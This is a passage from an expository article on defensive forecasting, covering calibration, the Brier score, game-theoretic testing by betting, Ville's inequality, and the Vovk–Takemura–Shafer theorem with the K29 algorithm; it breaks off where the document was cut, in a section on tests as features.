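# Defensive forecasting: calibrated probabilities without assumptions about the data

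## Probability forecasts, calibration and testing by betting

Defensive forecasting produces probability forecasts, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, without assuming anything about the process that generates the data. The forecaster starts from a statistical test, written as a strategy for betting against the forecasts, and picks each probability so that the strategy cannot make money, whatever the outcome. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced the method in the 2005 paper *Defensive Forecasting*. It grew out of game-theoretic probability, a foundation for probability theory that Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk built on betting games. In that theory, a law of probability holds if a bettor who never risks bankruptcy could grow rich whenever the law fails.

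### The forecasting protocol

Forecasting proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$, a player called Reality shows a context $x_t$. A player called Forecaster then announces a probability $p_t$ between 0 and 1, and Reality reveals the outcome $y_t$, which is 0 or 1. After $T$ rounds, the record contains the context, forecast and outcome from each round.

For a weather service, $x_t$ might be the evening's pressure charts and satellite images, $p_t$ the announced probability of rain for the next day, and $y_t$ the rain gauge result, recorded as 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day. Forecaster may be a meteorologist, a formula or a neural network. Reality may be just the outcomes that occur, but the order of moves also allows the worst case, in which an adversary picks each outcome after seeing the forecast. The protocol does not require days to resemble one another or rain to have a true probability.

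### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

A dry day does not refute a forecast of 70%. Any verdict has to rest on many rounds, and the simplest one compares totals. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, calls predictions calibrated on a set of events if they add up to the number of events that happen:

$$\sum_t p_t = \sum_t y_t .$$

If a hundred forecasts of a 60% chance of rain are calibrated in this sense, it rains on sixty of the days. A street vendor who loses the same amount on every wet day can calculate the season's loss from that total, without knowing which days will be wet. Höltgen turns this into a small theorem. If events are grouped by how much each outcome is worth to the person deciding, and the forecasts are calibrated within every group, the total value the person expects equals the total value they receive.

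The sum of the forecast probabilities can easily match the number of rainy days, since forecasts that are too high on some days can offset forecasts that are too low on others. Calibration therefore usually requires agreement at each forecast value. It should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, about 20% of the days with a 20% forecast, and so on.

Perfectly calibrated forecasts can still differ in resolution, the degree to which they separate cases whose outcomes differ. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives an example in which it rains on every odd day and never on an even day. One forecaster announces 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, while another announces 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated over any even number of days, but only the first forecaster's announcements are useful for deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

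The Brier score takes in both qualities. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome,

$$B = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t-p_t)^2 ,$$

and lower is better. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split it into parts, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. Let $P_k$ run over the distinct forecast values, let $n_k$ be the number of rounds with forecast $P_k$, let $f_k$ be the frequency of rain in those rounds, and let $\bar y$ be the frequency of rain overall. Then

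$$B=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{T}(f_k-P_k)^2\;-\;\sum_k \frac{n_k}{T}(f_k-\bar y)^2\;+\;\bar y(1-\bar y).$$

The first sum measures miscalibration. Meteorologists call it "reliability", although a large value means poor calibration. The subtracted sum is resolution, and the last term depends only on the weather. In the alternating climate the last term is 0.25, and the table below compares the forecasters. The bottom row is a variant that Foster and Hart also mention, a forecaster who spots the pattern but understates it.

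| Forecast on odd / even days | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 75% / 25% | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

The miscalibrated forecaster in the bottom row scores better than the calibrated one who always announces 50%. Foster and Hart conclude that expertise should be judged by the Brier score, not by calibration alone.

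The score is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, who worried that forecasters would game the scoring system instead of reporting what they thought. His score removes the incentive to do so because a forecaster who believes in a probability $q$ and announces $p$ expects a score of $(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$, which is smallest at $p=q$. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so his numbers are twice those of the formula above. Ten actual rain forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale. A constant forecast of 30%, the true frequency over those ten occasions, would have scored 0.42. He found clear miscalibration in a longer series of 85 forecasts, where it rained no more than half the time in any band of forecasts, even though the bands ran up to 80–100%.

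### Betting against the forecasts

A Brier score ranks forecasters, but it is not enough by itself to determine when to stop believing one of them. Game-theoretic probability addresses this by adding a third player, Skeptic, who bets.

Read the forecast $p_t$ as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. After Forecaster names the price and before Reality reveals the outcome, Skeptic buys $s_t$ tickets. The number may be a fraction, and a negative number means that Skeptic sells. Skeptic starts with capital $K_0=1$, and each round changes it by the rule

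$$K_t = K_{t-1}+s_t\,(y_t-p_t).$$

Skeptic may never make a bet that could push the capital below zero. Each ticket Skeptic buys loses $p_t$ on a dry day, so Skeptic can buy at most $K_{t-1}/p_t$ tickets. Each ticket Skeptic sells loses $1-p_t$ on a wet day, so Skeptic can sell at most $K_{t-1}/(1-p_t)$.

Suppose Skeptic thinks that the service announces rain too confidently, and every evening sells tickets numbering half the current capital.

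| Day | Forecast | Tickets | Outcome | Gain | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.50 | dry | +0.40 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.70 | dry | +0.42 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 0.7 | −0.91 | rain | −0.27 | 1.55 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.77 | dry | +0.62 | 2.17 |
| 5 | 0.9 | −1.08 | dry | +0.97 | 3.14 |

Skeptic has roughly tripled the money in five days, which is only suggestive. Persistent error shows up quickly. If the service announced 80% every day while it rained on every other day, the same strategy would multiply the capital by $1.4\times0.9=1.26$ every two days, bringing it to about 20 times its starting value after 26 days. If the service announced 50% instead, the strategy would lose more than half of its money over that time.

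Any such strategy implies a rival forecast. For example, when the service announces 80%, the Skeptic in the table bets exactly as if the chance of rain were 72%. Shafer (2010), in *A Betting Interpretation for Probabilities and Dempster-Shafer Degrees of Belief*, shows that when the forecasts come from a probability distribution, Skeptic's final capital equals a likelihood ratio, the probability that some alternative distribution gives to the observed outcomes divided by the probability that the forecasts give them.

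How large Skeptic's capital must be before anyone abandons the forecasts is a matter of judgement, but the rules for counting it are strict. Shafer (2023), in *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis*, proposes as a basic principle that bets discredit a forecaster to the extent that they multiply the money they risk. Skeptic may not borrow to keep betting. Only the final capital counts, because a bettor who reached a peak but kept playing and lost no longer has the money. Someone who places several separate series of bets against the same forecaster must report the total and not just the winning ones. Skeptic may otherwise improvise, stop at any time, or continue with a new experiment because the early results looked interesting, although standard significance tests do not permit the last of these.

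### Validity and universality

Two theorems support treating capital as evidence. To allow comparison with ordinary statistics, both assume that Forecaster's probabilities come from a probability distribution $P$ over whole sequences of outcomes, so each $p_t$ is the probability under $P$ of rain on day $t$, given the outcomes on earlier days.

Validity, as Vovk and colleagues call it, protects a good forecaster from being wrongly discredited. If Reality's outcomes follow $P$, then for any positive number $C$ the probability that Skeptic's capital ever reaches $C$ is at most $1/C$. Given the past, $y_t$ has expected value $p_t$, so the expected gain on every bet is zero whatever the stake, and expected capital stays at 1. Let Skeptic stop betting the moment the capital reaches $C$. Expected capital is still 1, and the capital itself is never negative and is at least $C$ on every sequence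 where the target is reached. So $C$ times the probability of reaching the target cannot exceed 1.

This bound is called Ville's inequality. A capital of 20 corresponds to the 5% level and a capital of 100 to the 1% level, while the 3.14 in the table could arise against perfect forecasts with a probability of up to 32%. The bound covers all rounds of the game at once, so Skeptic cannot get around it by choosing when to stop. Statisticians now use the same idea under other names. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) calls the payoff of a one-round bet of this kind an e-variable and the evolving capital an e-process.

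Universality is the converse and is due to the French mathematician Jean Ville. If an event $A$ has probability less than $\epsilon$ under $P$, there is a betting strategy that never risks bankruptcy and whose capital eventually stays above $1/\epsilon$ whenever $A$ happens. If $A$ has probability zero, there is such a strategy whose capital grows to infinity whenever $A$ happens.

For an event $A$ that is settled in a finite number of days, Skeptic bets so that the capital always equals the current probability of $A$ divided by its initial probability. This ratio starts at 1 and ends at $1/P(A)$ if $A$ happens. For example, suppose the service forecasts a 10% chance of rain on each of three days, independently, and $A$ is rain on all three, which has probability 1 in 1,000. Each evening Skeptic spends the whole capital on tickets at a price of 0.1, so each wet day multiplies the capital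 by ten, and three wet days turn 1 into 1,000. Events that depend on an infinite sequence need a more careful construction.

Every conventional test that rejects $P$ when some improbable event occurs thus has a counterpart in betting. The theorem is limited in practice, though, because to follow the strategy for $A$, Skeptic must know what $P$ would forecast on later days after each possible sequence of weather. A forecaster who decides each probability only on the evening it is announced does not provide this information.

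### A law of probability as a betting strategy

Skeptic can test many classical laws without such knowledge, using the forecasts that Forecaster actually makes. The standard example is the law of large numbers, which for forecasts requires that the average of $y_t-p_t$ tend to zero, so that the frequency of rain approaches the average forecast.

The strategy is to stake a fixed fraction of capital. Choose a small $\epsilon$, at most one half, and buy $s_t=\epsilon K_{t-1}$ tickets every round. Each round then multiplies the capital by $1+\epsilon(y_t-p_t)$, which is always positive, so

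$$K_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(1+\epsilon(y_t-p_t)\bigr).$$

Suppose this product has not exceeded some number $C$. Take logarithms and use the inequality $\ln(1+u)\ge u-u^2$, which holds for $u$ between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. Since $(y_t-p_t)^2$ is never more than 1,

$$\epsilon\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t-p_t)-\epsilon^2T\le\ln C,
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t-p_t)\le\frac{\ln C}{\epsilon T}+\epsilon .$$

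As $T$ grows, the term with $\ln C$ vanishes, so unless Skeptic's capital grows without limit, the frequency of rain cannot in the long run exceed the average forecast by more than $\epsilon$. The inequality also applies to a finite record. Over 1,000 days, with $\epsilon$ set to about 0.068, if the frequency of rain exceeds the average forecast by more than 13.6 percentage points, the strategy must have turned a capital of 1 into more than 100.

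This strategy catches only forecasts that are too low. To catch forecasts that are too high as well, Skeptic divides the money between two accounts and uses $-\epsilon$ in the second, which is the strategy in the table above. To force the average all the way to zero, Shafer and Vovk (2001), in *The Bounded Strong Law of Large Numbers*, divide the capital among infinitely many accounts, with $\epsilon$ equal to a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. No account can lose more than its own share, and if a single account grows without limit, so does the total. An account might still reach ever higher peaks and fall back after each, so they split the money again and have each part stop betting permanently once it reaches a target, with higher targets for later parts. Later losses then cannot erase the winnings.

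For every sequence, either the average error tends to zero or Skeptic becomes infinitely rich without ever having risked more than the initial 1. This is what "almost surely" means in game-theoretic probability. Shafer and Vovk illustrate it with the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if the Democratic candidate wins the US presidential election. If the elections went on forever and there were no trading costs, then either the average price would approach the frequency of Democratic wins or a trader with a dollar to lose could make unlimited money, no matter how the traders arrived at their prices.

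Skeptic can also bet selectively. If Skeptic buys or sells only on evenings when the forecast is near 70%, the same calculation tests calibration at 70%. When and how much Skeptic bets determines what a strategy can detect.

### Cournot's principle

The theorems alone do not imply that Skeptic will stay poor. Drawing conclusions about the weather from them requires a further assumption, the oldest version of which is named after the nineteenth-century philosopher and economist Antoine Augustin Cournot. Cournot held that probability theory is connected to the world only by predicting that events of very small probability will not happen. In his view, if such an event does happen, the theory that gave it that probability is wrong. Émile Borel, Andrei Kolmogorov and other mathematicians accepted some form of this principle.

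One objection to the principle is that improbable things happen all the time. Every sequence of a hundred coin tosses has a negligible probability, and one of them has to occur. Defenders reply that the principle covers only events picked out beforehand, or events that stand out for some other reason, such as simplicity. Bruno de Finetti, who regarded a probability as one person's degree of belief, mocked "the so-called principle of Cournot" because he thought it followed from the meaning of probability and gave no information about the world. He still agreed, as *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018) recounts, that one should act as if very improbable events will not occur.

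The betting form of the assumption, which Shafer named Ville's principle in 2010, is that no strategy will multiply the capital it risks by a large factor. The two forms are equivalent when a full probability distribution is available, because an event of probability $\alpha$ corresponds to a bet that multiplies its stake by $1/\alpha$ if the event happens. But the betting form is less open to the objection about improbable events, because a bet on a sequence must be placed before the sequence is seen.

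The betting principle also applies more widely than Cournot's original principle. Shafer and Vovk (2001) point out in the *Introduction* to *Probability and Finance* that a weather forecaster has no probability distribution over whole sequences of days. The forecaster learns from experience and draws on information from outside any model. Supplying such a distribution would mean stating what the forecast would have been after every run of weather that never occurred. Cournot's original principle cannot be applied without that distribution, whereas Skeptic needs only tonight's price to bet. Shafer and Vovk treat the betting principle as optional. People who regard their probabilities as purely personal prices can do without it, and the theorems still hold.

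### From Ville to defensive forecasting

The idea that a probability is a price is as old as probability theory. In letters of 1654, Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat discussed how two players should divide the stakes of an unfinished game. Fermat counted equally likely cases, while Pascal worked backwards from the end of the game to find what each position was worth. *How to base probability theory on perfect-information games* (Shafer, Vovk and Chychyla, 2009) traces modern measure theory, which treats the probability of an event as the size of a set, to Fermat's approach, and game-theoretic probability to Pascal's. Kolmogorov's axioms of 1933 led most mathematicians to adopt measure theory.

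Ville revived the other approach in 1939, in a critique of Richard von Mises. Von Mises had defined probability as a limiting frequency that no rule for selecting a subsequence could alter. Ville replaced selection rules with betting strategies, whose capital processes he called martingales. He proved that for any law that holds with probability one, there is a betting strategy that can detect its failure.

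The British statistician Philip Dawid took the next step in the 1980s with his prequential principle, named from "predictive" and "sequential". It holds that a judgement of a forecaster should depend only on the forecasts actually made and the outcomes that followed. *Prequential probability* (Dawid and Vovk, 1999) gives an example of a criterion that violates the principle by comparing each day's outcome with the probability the forecaster's model gave for that day at the start, before any weather had been observed. Two models can issue identical forecasts every evening and still differ on those initial probabilities, so the criterion may pass one and fail the other on the same record of forecasts and outcomes. Judging a forecaster by Skeptic's capital satisfies the principle as long as the bets themselves depend only on that record.

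Dawid and Vovk already worked with a three-player game. Shafer and Vovk based a general theory on such games in *Probability and Finance* (2001) and a second book, *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Probability and Finance* (2019). The Game-Theoretic Probability and Finance Project's web page lists more than 50 working papers since the first book. Research continues on both the foundations and applications. *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability* (2025) derives forms of Ville's theorem for whole families of distributions, and *A game-theoretic probability approach to loopholes in CHSH experiments* (2026) applies the betting version of the law of large numbers to experiments on quantum correlations.

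In the 2001 book the strategies belong to Skeptic, and the theorems describe what Skeptic can achieve against any Forecaster. In each theorem, either the law holds or Skeptic grows rich. Defensive forecasting is instead a strategy for Forecaster. A Forecaster who could keep Skeptic's capital from growing would make the law hold for any sequence of outcomes. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes such a forecaster as a bookkeeper who needs no view of the future and only corrects past errors. Can a Forecaster who knows the tests in advance make forecasts that pass them on every sequence, even one that an adversary makes up along the way?

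## How a forecaster defeats a known betting strategy

Forecaster can pass any known test on every sequence if Skeptic's stake changes continuously with the forecast. Vovk and colleagues presented the proof, which takes only a few lines, at a workshop on artificial intelligence and statistics in January 2005. Vovk (2006), in *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*, credits it to Takemura.

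### The theorem and its proof

The game has the same players as before, but Skeptic now moves before Forecaster. After Reality shows the context $x_t$, Skeptic announces a stake function $S_t$, which states how many tickets Skeptic will buy at each possible price $p$ between 0 and 1. Negative values again mean selling. Forecaster studies the function and announces $p_t$, Reality reveals $y_t$, and Skeptic's capital changes to

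$$K_t=K_{t-1}+S_t(p_t)\,(y_t-p_t).$$

**Theorem.** If every $S_t$ is continuous, Forecaster has a strategy that ensures $K_0\ge K_1\ge K_2\ge\cdots$, whatever Skeptic and Reality do.

**Proof.** In each round Forecaster follows whichever of these rules applies.

- If $S_t(p)=0$ for some $p$, announce such a $p$. Skeptic buys nothing at that price, so the gain is zero for both outcomes.
- If $S_t(p)>0$ for every $p$, announce 1. Skeptic pays the full price of 1 for each ticket. The gain is $S_t(1)(y_t-1)$, which is zero if it rains and negative if it does not.
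- If $S_t(p)<0$ for every $p$, announce 0. Skeptic gives tickets away for nothing. The gain is $S_t(0)\,y_t$, which is zero on a dry day and negative on a wet one.

A continuous function that is positive at one point and negative at another equals zero somewhere between them, by the intermediate value theorem. So one of the rules always applies, which completes the proof.

Only the last step uses continuity. Suppose Skeptic buys one ticket at any price below 0.5 and sells one at any price of 0.5 or more. The stake jumps from 1 to −1, so no price makes it zero. Reality can choose rain after every forecast below 0.5 and a dry day after every other forecast, and Skeptic gains at least half a ticket's payout per round. Forecaster has to randomize against betting strategies with such jumps.

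The order of moves matters for the same reason. If Skeptic could choose the stake after hearing $p_t$, Skeptic could act like the one with the jump at 0.5 and, with Reality's help, win every round. Committing to a continuous function first prevents this. Skeptic may still choose a new function each round and agree on it with Reality, and the rule against risking bankruptcy no longer applies. Reality still moves last and sees everything.

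A betting strategy of the kind described in the previous section supplies the functions $S_t$. When Forecaster has to move, the past record and the current context are already known, so the stake depends only on the forecast Forecaster is about to make. Vovk and colleagues call the theorem a "meta-theorem" because it turns each law that has a continuous betting strategy into a forecasting method that guarantees the law.

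How much the continuity condition excludes is debatable. The strategies that Shafer and Vovk constructed in their 2001 book are continuous, and Vovk and colleagues conjecture that every natural result of classical probability leads to a continuous strategy. Shafer (2006), in *The Game-Theoretic Framework for Probability*, adds an argument from the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that a computable function of a real number must be continuous. A program can read only finitely many digits of its input before it answers, so it cannot always tell a number just below 0.5 from 0.5 itself. The argument is weaker for forecasts in actual use, because a weather service announces round percentages and anyone can check whether 49% is less than 50%.

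### A worked example

Suppose that Skeptic uses the stake function

$$S(p)=A+Bp,$$

where $A$ is the sum of the past errors $y_i-p_i$ and $B$ is the sum of the past errors each multiplied by its forecast, $p_i(y_i-p_i)$. A positive $A$ means that the forecasts have been too low overall, in which case Skeptic has reason to buy. $B$ does the same job but gives high forecasts more weight.

Before the first round there are no errors, so $S(p)=0$ for every $p$ and any forecast will do. Forecaster starts with 0.5, and the first three outcomes are 1, 0 and 1.

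After the first outcome, the error is $1-0.5=0.5$. This gives $A=0.5$ and $B=0.5\times0.5=0.25$, so $S(p)=0.5+0.25p$. This is positive for every $p$ from 0 to 1, so Forecaster announces 1.

The second outcome is 0, an error of −1. Now $A=0.5-1=-0.5$ and $B=0.25+1\times(-1)=-0.75$. The function $S(p)=-0.5-0.75p$ is negative everywhere, and Forecaster announces 0.

The third forecast was 0 and the outcome is 1, so the error is +1. This raises $A$ to 0.5 but leaves $B$ at −0.75, because $B$ changes by the forecast times the error, $0\times1=0$. The function $S(p)=0.5-0.75p$ is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so Forecaster announces the root between them, $p=0.5/0.75=2/3$.

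| Round | $S(p)$ | Forecast | Outcome | Skeptic's gain | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | $0.5+0.25p$ | 1 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | $-0.5-0.75p$ | 0 | 1 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 4 | $0.5-0.75p$ | 2/3 | either | 0 | −0.25 |

Forecaster was as wrong as possible in rounds 2 and 3, yet Skeptic lost money both times. Skeptic bet on rain in round 2 because the first forecast was too low, and against rain in round 3 because the second was too high. The theorem guarantees that a particular bettor won't make money against Forecaster, but not that the forecasts will be accurate.

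### Finding the root by bisection

If $S$ is a straight line, Forecaster can find its root with one division. Other stake functions rarely have a formula for the root, but Forecaster can use bisection, which needs only the sign of $S$. Forecaster starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and evaluates $S$ at the midpoint. If the value is positive, Forecaster discards the left half, and otherwise the right half. Forecaster then repeats this step on the remaining half.

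For $S(p)=0.5-0.75p$, the first midpoint is 0.5, where $S=0.125$, so the search moves to the interval from 0.5 to 1. At 0.75, $S=-0.0625$, which leaves 0.5 to 0.75. At 0.625, $S$ is about 0.03, which leaves 0.625 to 0.75, and further steps approach the root at 2/3. The search always leads to a safe forecast, where Skeptic cannot gain. When $S$ is positive at 0 and negative at 1, as here, the remaining interval always contains a change of sign, so the search closes in on a root. If $S$ is positive everywhere, the search discards the left half every time and closes in on 1. If $S$ is negative everywhere, it closes in on 0. The search can miss a root where $S$ rises from negative to positive. With $S(p)=p-0.3$, for example, it discards the half that contains the root at 0.3 and closes in on 1 instead.

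Vovk and colleagues stopped after ten halvings and announced the midpoint of the remaining interval, which lies within 0.0005 of a root if $S$ is positive at 0 and negative at 1. Perdomo and Recht use a variant they call anticorrelation search. It checks the endpoints first, announcing 1 if $S(1)\ge0$ and 0 if $S(0)\le0$, and bisects only if neither holds. Announcing 1 is safe whenever $S(1)\ge0$, even if $S$ has roots elsewhere, because a buyer who pays 1 for a ticket cannot profit.

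An approximate root leaves $S(p_t)$ slightly away from zero, so Skeptic can make a tiny gain. Forecaster can make this gain as small as they like by halving the interval more times.

### A weak test and an empty forecast

A Forecaster who passes a test has met only that test's requirement. For example, in one strategy from the previous section, Skeptic buys tickets worth a fixed fraction of his capital, whatever the price, and grows rich if the frequency of rain stays above the average forecast. His stake is positive at every price, so the second rule applies in every round, and Forecaster announces a 100% chance of rain every day. These forecasts pass the test because the frequency of rain can't exceed 100%.

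Skeptic can add the second account, which sells tickets and profits when forecasts are too high. Vovk and colleagues show that for very small bets the combined stake has the same sign as the sum of past errors. This stake still does not depend on $p$, so Forecaster announces 1 when the sum is positive and 0 when it is negative.

Suppose Forecaster starts at 0.5. If the first day is wet, the sum of errors is +0.5 and the next forecast is 1. If the next day is wet too, the sum stays at +0.5 and the forecast stays at 1. If it is dry, the sum falls to −0.5 and the forecast drops to 0. Forecaster is simply repeating the last outcome. With $p_t=y_{t-1}$ from the second round on, the terms of the sum cancel in pairs:

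$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t-p_t)=y_T-p_1 .$$

The average error is therefore at most $1/T$ for any first forecast, and exactly $1/(2T)$ for a first forecast of 0.5. Perdomo and Recht observe that no method can guarantee less than $1/(2T)$. The last outcome comes after the last forecast, and its two possible values give sums of errors that differ by 1, so at least one sum is $1/2$ or more from zero.

This near-perfect result is not evidence of skill. In the alternating climate of the previous section, the forecaster who repeats the last outcome announces 0% before every wet day after the first and 100% before every dry day. Every forecast after the first is completely wrong, and the Brier score approaches 1, the worst possible value, but the average error is still at most $1/(2T)$.

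A forecaster who knows the true probability does worse on this test than one who repeats the last outcome. Over 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, always announcing 50% typically gives a sum of errors of around 50 in either direction. Repeating the last outcome gives a sum of 0.5, even though the forecast is wrong on half of the tosses. Vovk and colleagues conclude that Forecaster performs this task "too well", and that useful forecasts require stakes that depend on $p$.

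### From many small bets to the K29 algorithm

Calibration asks for agreement at every forecast value, so Skeptic needs bets that concentrate on one value at a time. Vovk and colleagues give Skeptic a pair of accounts for each of many values $c_j$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each pair bets heavily when the forecast is close to $c_j$ and hardly at all when it is far away. A bell curve of width $\sigma$ sets the size of the bet and keeps the stake continuous:

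$$I_j(p)=\exp\left(-\frac{(p-c_j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

One account in the pair buys tickets numbering $\epsilon I_j(p)$ times its capital, and the other sells by the same rule. Each past round $i$ has multiplied the first account by $1+\epsilon I_j(p_i)(y_i-p_i)$ and the second by $1-\epsilon I_j(p_i)(y_i-p_i)$. If all accounts start with one unit, the total stake is

$$S_t(p)=\epsilon\sum_j I_j(p)\left[\prod_{i<t}\bigl(1+\epsilon I_j(p_i)(y_i-p_i)\bigr)-\prod_{i<t}\bigl(1-\epsilon I_j(p_i)(y_i-p_i)\bigr)\right].$$

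In trials the value of $\epsilon$ had made little difference as long as it was small, so they let it shrink towards zero. Multiplying out the products then leaves only the terms with a single factor of $\epsilon$, and the bracket becomes approximately

$$2\epsilon\sum_{i<t}I_j(p_i)(y_i-p_i).$$

The whole stake now carries a factor of $2\epsilon^2$. Forecaster can drop it, since a positive constant changes neither the sign of $S_t$ nor its roots. Adding over the accounts first and the past rounds second gives

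$$S_t(p)=\sum_{i<t}K(p,p_i)\,(y_i-p_i),\qquad K(p,p_i)=\sum_j I_j(p)I_j(p_i).$$

The function $K(p,p_i)$, which has no connection with the capital $K_t$, is a kernel, a measure of how similar two forecasts are. When the values $c_j$ lie close together, an integral over $c$ can replace the sum over $j$. The exponent contains

$$(c-p)^2+(c-p_i)^2=2\left(c-\frac{p+p_i}{2}\right)^2+\frac{(p-p_i)^2}{2}.$$

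Integrating the first term gives nearly the same number for every pair of forecasts, apart from small effects near 0 and 1. Only the second term matters, and up to a constant it yields the Gaussian kernel, which shrinks quickly as the two forecasts move apart:

$$K(p,p_i)=e^{-(p-p_i)^2/(4\sigma^2)}.$$

In each round, the resulting method, the K29 algorithm, computes this weighted sum of past errors and forecasts a probability at which the sum is zero. If there is none, it forecasts 1 or 0. With $\sigma=0.01$, an error made at a forecast of 0.70 has full weight when the sum is evaluated at 0.70, 37% weight at 0.72 and 0.2% weight at 0.75. Shafer interprets the rule as choosing the forecast value at which calibration has been best so far.

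The outcomes 1, 0, 1 from the worked example show how local bets change the forecasts. K29 again starts from 0.5 and, like the earlier rule, announces 1 in the second round because the only error so far is positive. After the second outcome, the errors are +0.5 at the forecast 0.5 and −1 at the forecast 1. The weighted sum is positive near 0.5 and negative near 1, and it crosses zero about midway, so the third forecast is 0.75, where the earlier rule gave 0. The third outcome adds a positive error at 0.75, which raises the fourth forecast to about 0.87.

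Letting $\epsilon$ vanish simplified the stakes. The theorem still applies to them because they are continuous, but the argument that Skeptic's winnings would expose poor calibration no longer does. Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues acknowledge in *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* that this informal derivation made it impossible to state the properties of K29 formally. They derive the algorithm again, directly from a betting strategy for the weak law of large numbers, the version that concerns a finite number of rounds. Kolmogorov proved the corresponding classical result in 1929, hence the name K29. The new derivation supplies error bounds and allows other kernels, including ones that compare contexts as well as forecasts.

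### The first experiments

Vovk and colleagues first ran K29 with $\sigma=0.01$ on 1,000 random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. They compared it with Laplace's rule, which forecasts $(k+1)/(t+1)$ in round $t$ after $k$ ones in the earlier rounds. This is the past frequency of ones, counted as if one extra 0 and one extra 1 had already occurred. Laplace's rule suits a source whose probability of producing a 1 never changes. K29 does not assume such a source, yet the plotted forecasts of the two methods were almost indistinguishable.

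They then continued the sequence with 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. K29 moved down fairly quickly once the zeros began. A run of zeros produces negative errors at the value Forecaster is announcing, so the weighted sum becomes negative there and its root moves lower. Laplace's rule gives every past bit equal weight, so it reacts slowly. If the random bits contained about 500 ones, its forecast would be about 25% after all the zeros and 50% after all the ones.

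When the ones began, K29's forecast moved back up but stayed around 50% for a while before rising further, probably because K29 never discards old errors. The errors from forecasts near 50% in the first 1,000 rounds still count in full, and new errors have to outweigh them before the root can move past that level.

The experiments show the algorithm's forecasts for one artificial sequence as plots, without a score such as Brier's. Vovk then studied K29 on a popular benchmark data set in October 2004, according to the Rutgers–Royal Holloway research group's *Working Papers*. Vovk and colleagues report that K29 performed well on it.

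### Levin, Kakade and Foster

The central idea is older than the 2005 paper. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, writes that Leonid Levin "essentially introduced" the continuous form of the method in a 1976 paper, and that two groups later rediscovered it.

Levin was working on algorithmic randomness, the theory of when an individual outcome, such as an infinite string of bits, looks as if a given probability distribution had produced it. A test assigns each outcome a nonnegative number whose average under the distribution is at most 1. This number is like the payoff of a bet that costs 1, and a large payoff is evidence against the distribution. Levin let the test depend on the distribution as well as on the outcome, just as Skeptic's stake depends on the forecast. He then stated that some distribution, now called a neutral measure, keeps the payoff at or below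 1 for every possible outcome, so that every outcome looks random under it.

In *Uniform test of algorithmic randomness over a general space*, Gács notes that Levin's paper contained no proofs and supplies one. For a single round with two outcomes, the argument becomes a second proof of the 2005 theorem. The set of forecasts at which Skeptic gains nothing if the day is dry contains 0, and the set at which Skeptic gains nothing if it rains contains 1. Every forecast belongs to at least one of these sets, because the possible gains $-pS(p)$ and $(1-p)S(p)$ cannot both be positive. Because $S$ is continuous, both sets include their boundary points, so they cannot cover the interval from 0 to 1 without overlapping. At any forecast in the overlap, Skeptic gains nothing whether or not it rains. For more outcomes, Gács uses Sperner's lemma, a combinatorial result that also underlies Brouwer's fixed-point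 theorem. In *A Randomness Test Formalism for Neutral Measures and Beyond*, Canel (2026) instead follows a later proof by Day and Miller that uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem.

Levin's neutral measure has to withstand every test that a program can carry out. This is a much stronger requirement than a forecasting algorithm has to meet, and it makes the measure impractical. Gács proves that for outcomes that are whole numbers or infinity, no program can approximate a neutral measure steadily from above or from below. Defensive forecasting deals with one chosen betting strategy, one round at a time, so each round only requires finding a root.

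Sham Kakade and Dean Foster arrived at the method through game theory in 2004. The known ways of guaranteeing calibration required a forecaster to randomize and to hide the forecast until Reality had chosen the outcome, which is awkward for published forecasts. Kakade and Foster wanted a public forecast that all players of a game could use to choose their actions. *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* proves that a forecaster can pass every calibration test whose weights change gradually with the forecast, without randomizing.

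Kakade and Foster's algorithm, Forecast the Fixed Point, places a grid over the possible forecasts and keeps a running average error at each grid point, dividing each new error among the nearest points. It then shifts every possible forecast by the average error in its neighborhood and announces a forecast that the shift leaves unchanged. At that forecast, the weighted past errors sum to zero. For yes-or-no outcomes, this is the K29 equation with triangular weights instead of bell curves. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) describes the two groups' calibration results as independent. Kakade and Foster built their algorithm for calibration alone, whereas the theorem of Vovk, Takemura and Shafer applies to any continuous betting strategy.

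## Choosing the tests: features, kernels and what each choice guarantees

Forecaster can defeat any continuous betting strategy, so the method's designer has to decide which one is worth defeating. The forecasts are guaranteed to pass only the tests in that strategy. In *Predictions as statements and decisions*, Vovk treats a probability forecast as a statement that outcomes can falsify, and holds that whoever issues it should agree in advance on how to test it. Defensive forecasting also uses the agreed tests to determine the forecasts.

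### Tests as features

A test is a function $f(x,p)$ of context and forecast that weights the forecast errors. Forecasts pass the test if the weighted sum

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(x_t,p_t)\,(y_t-p_t)$$

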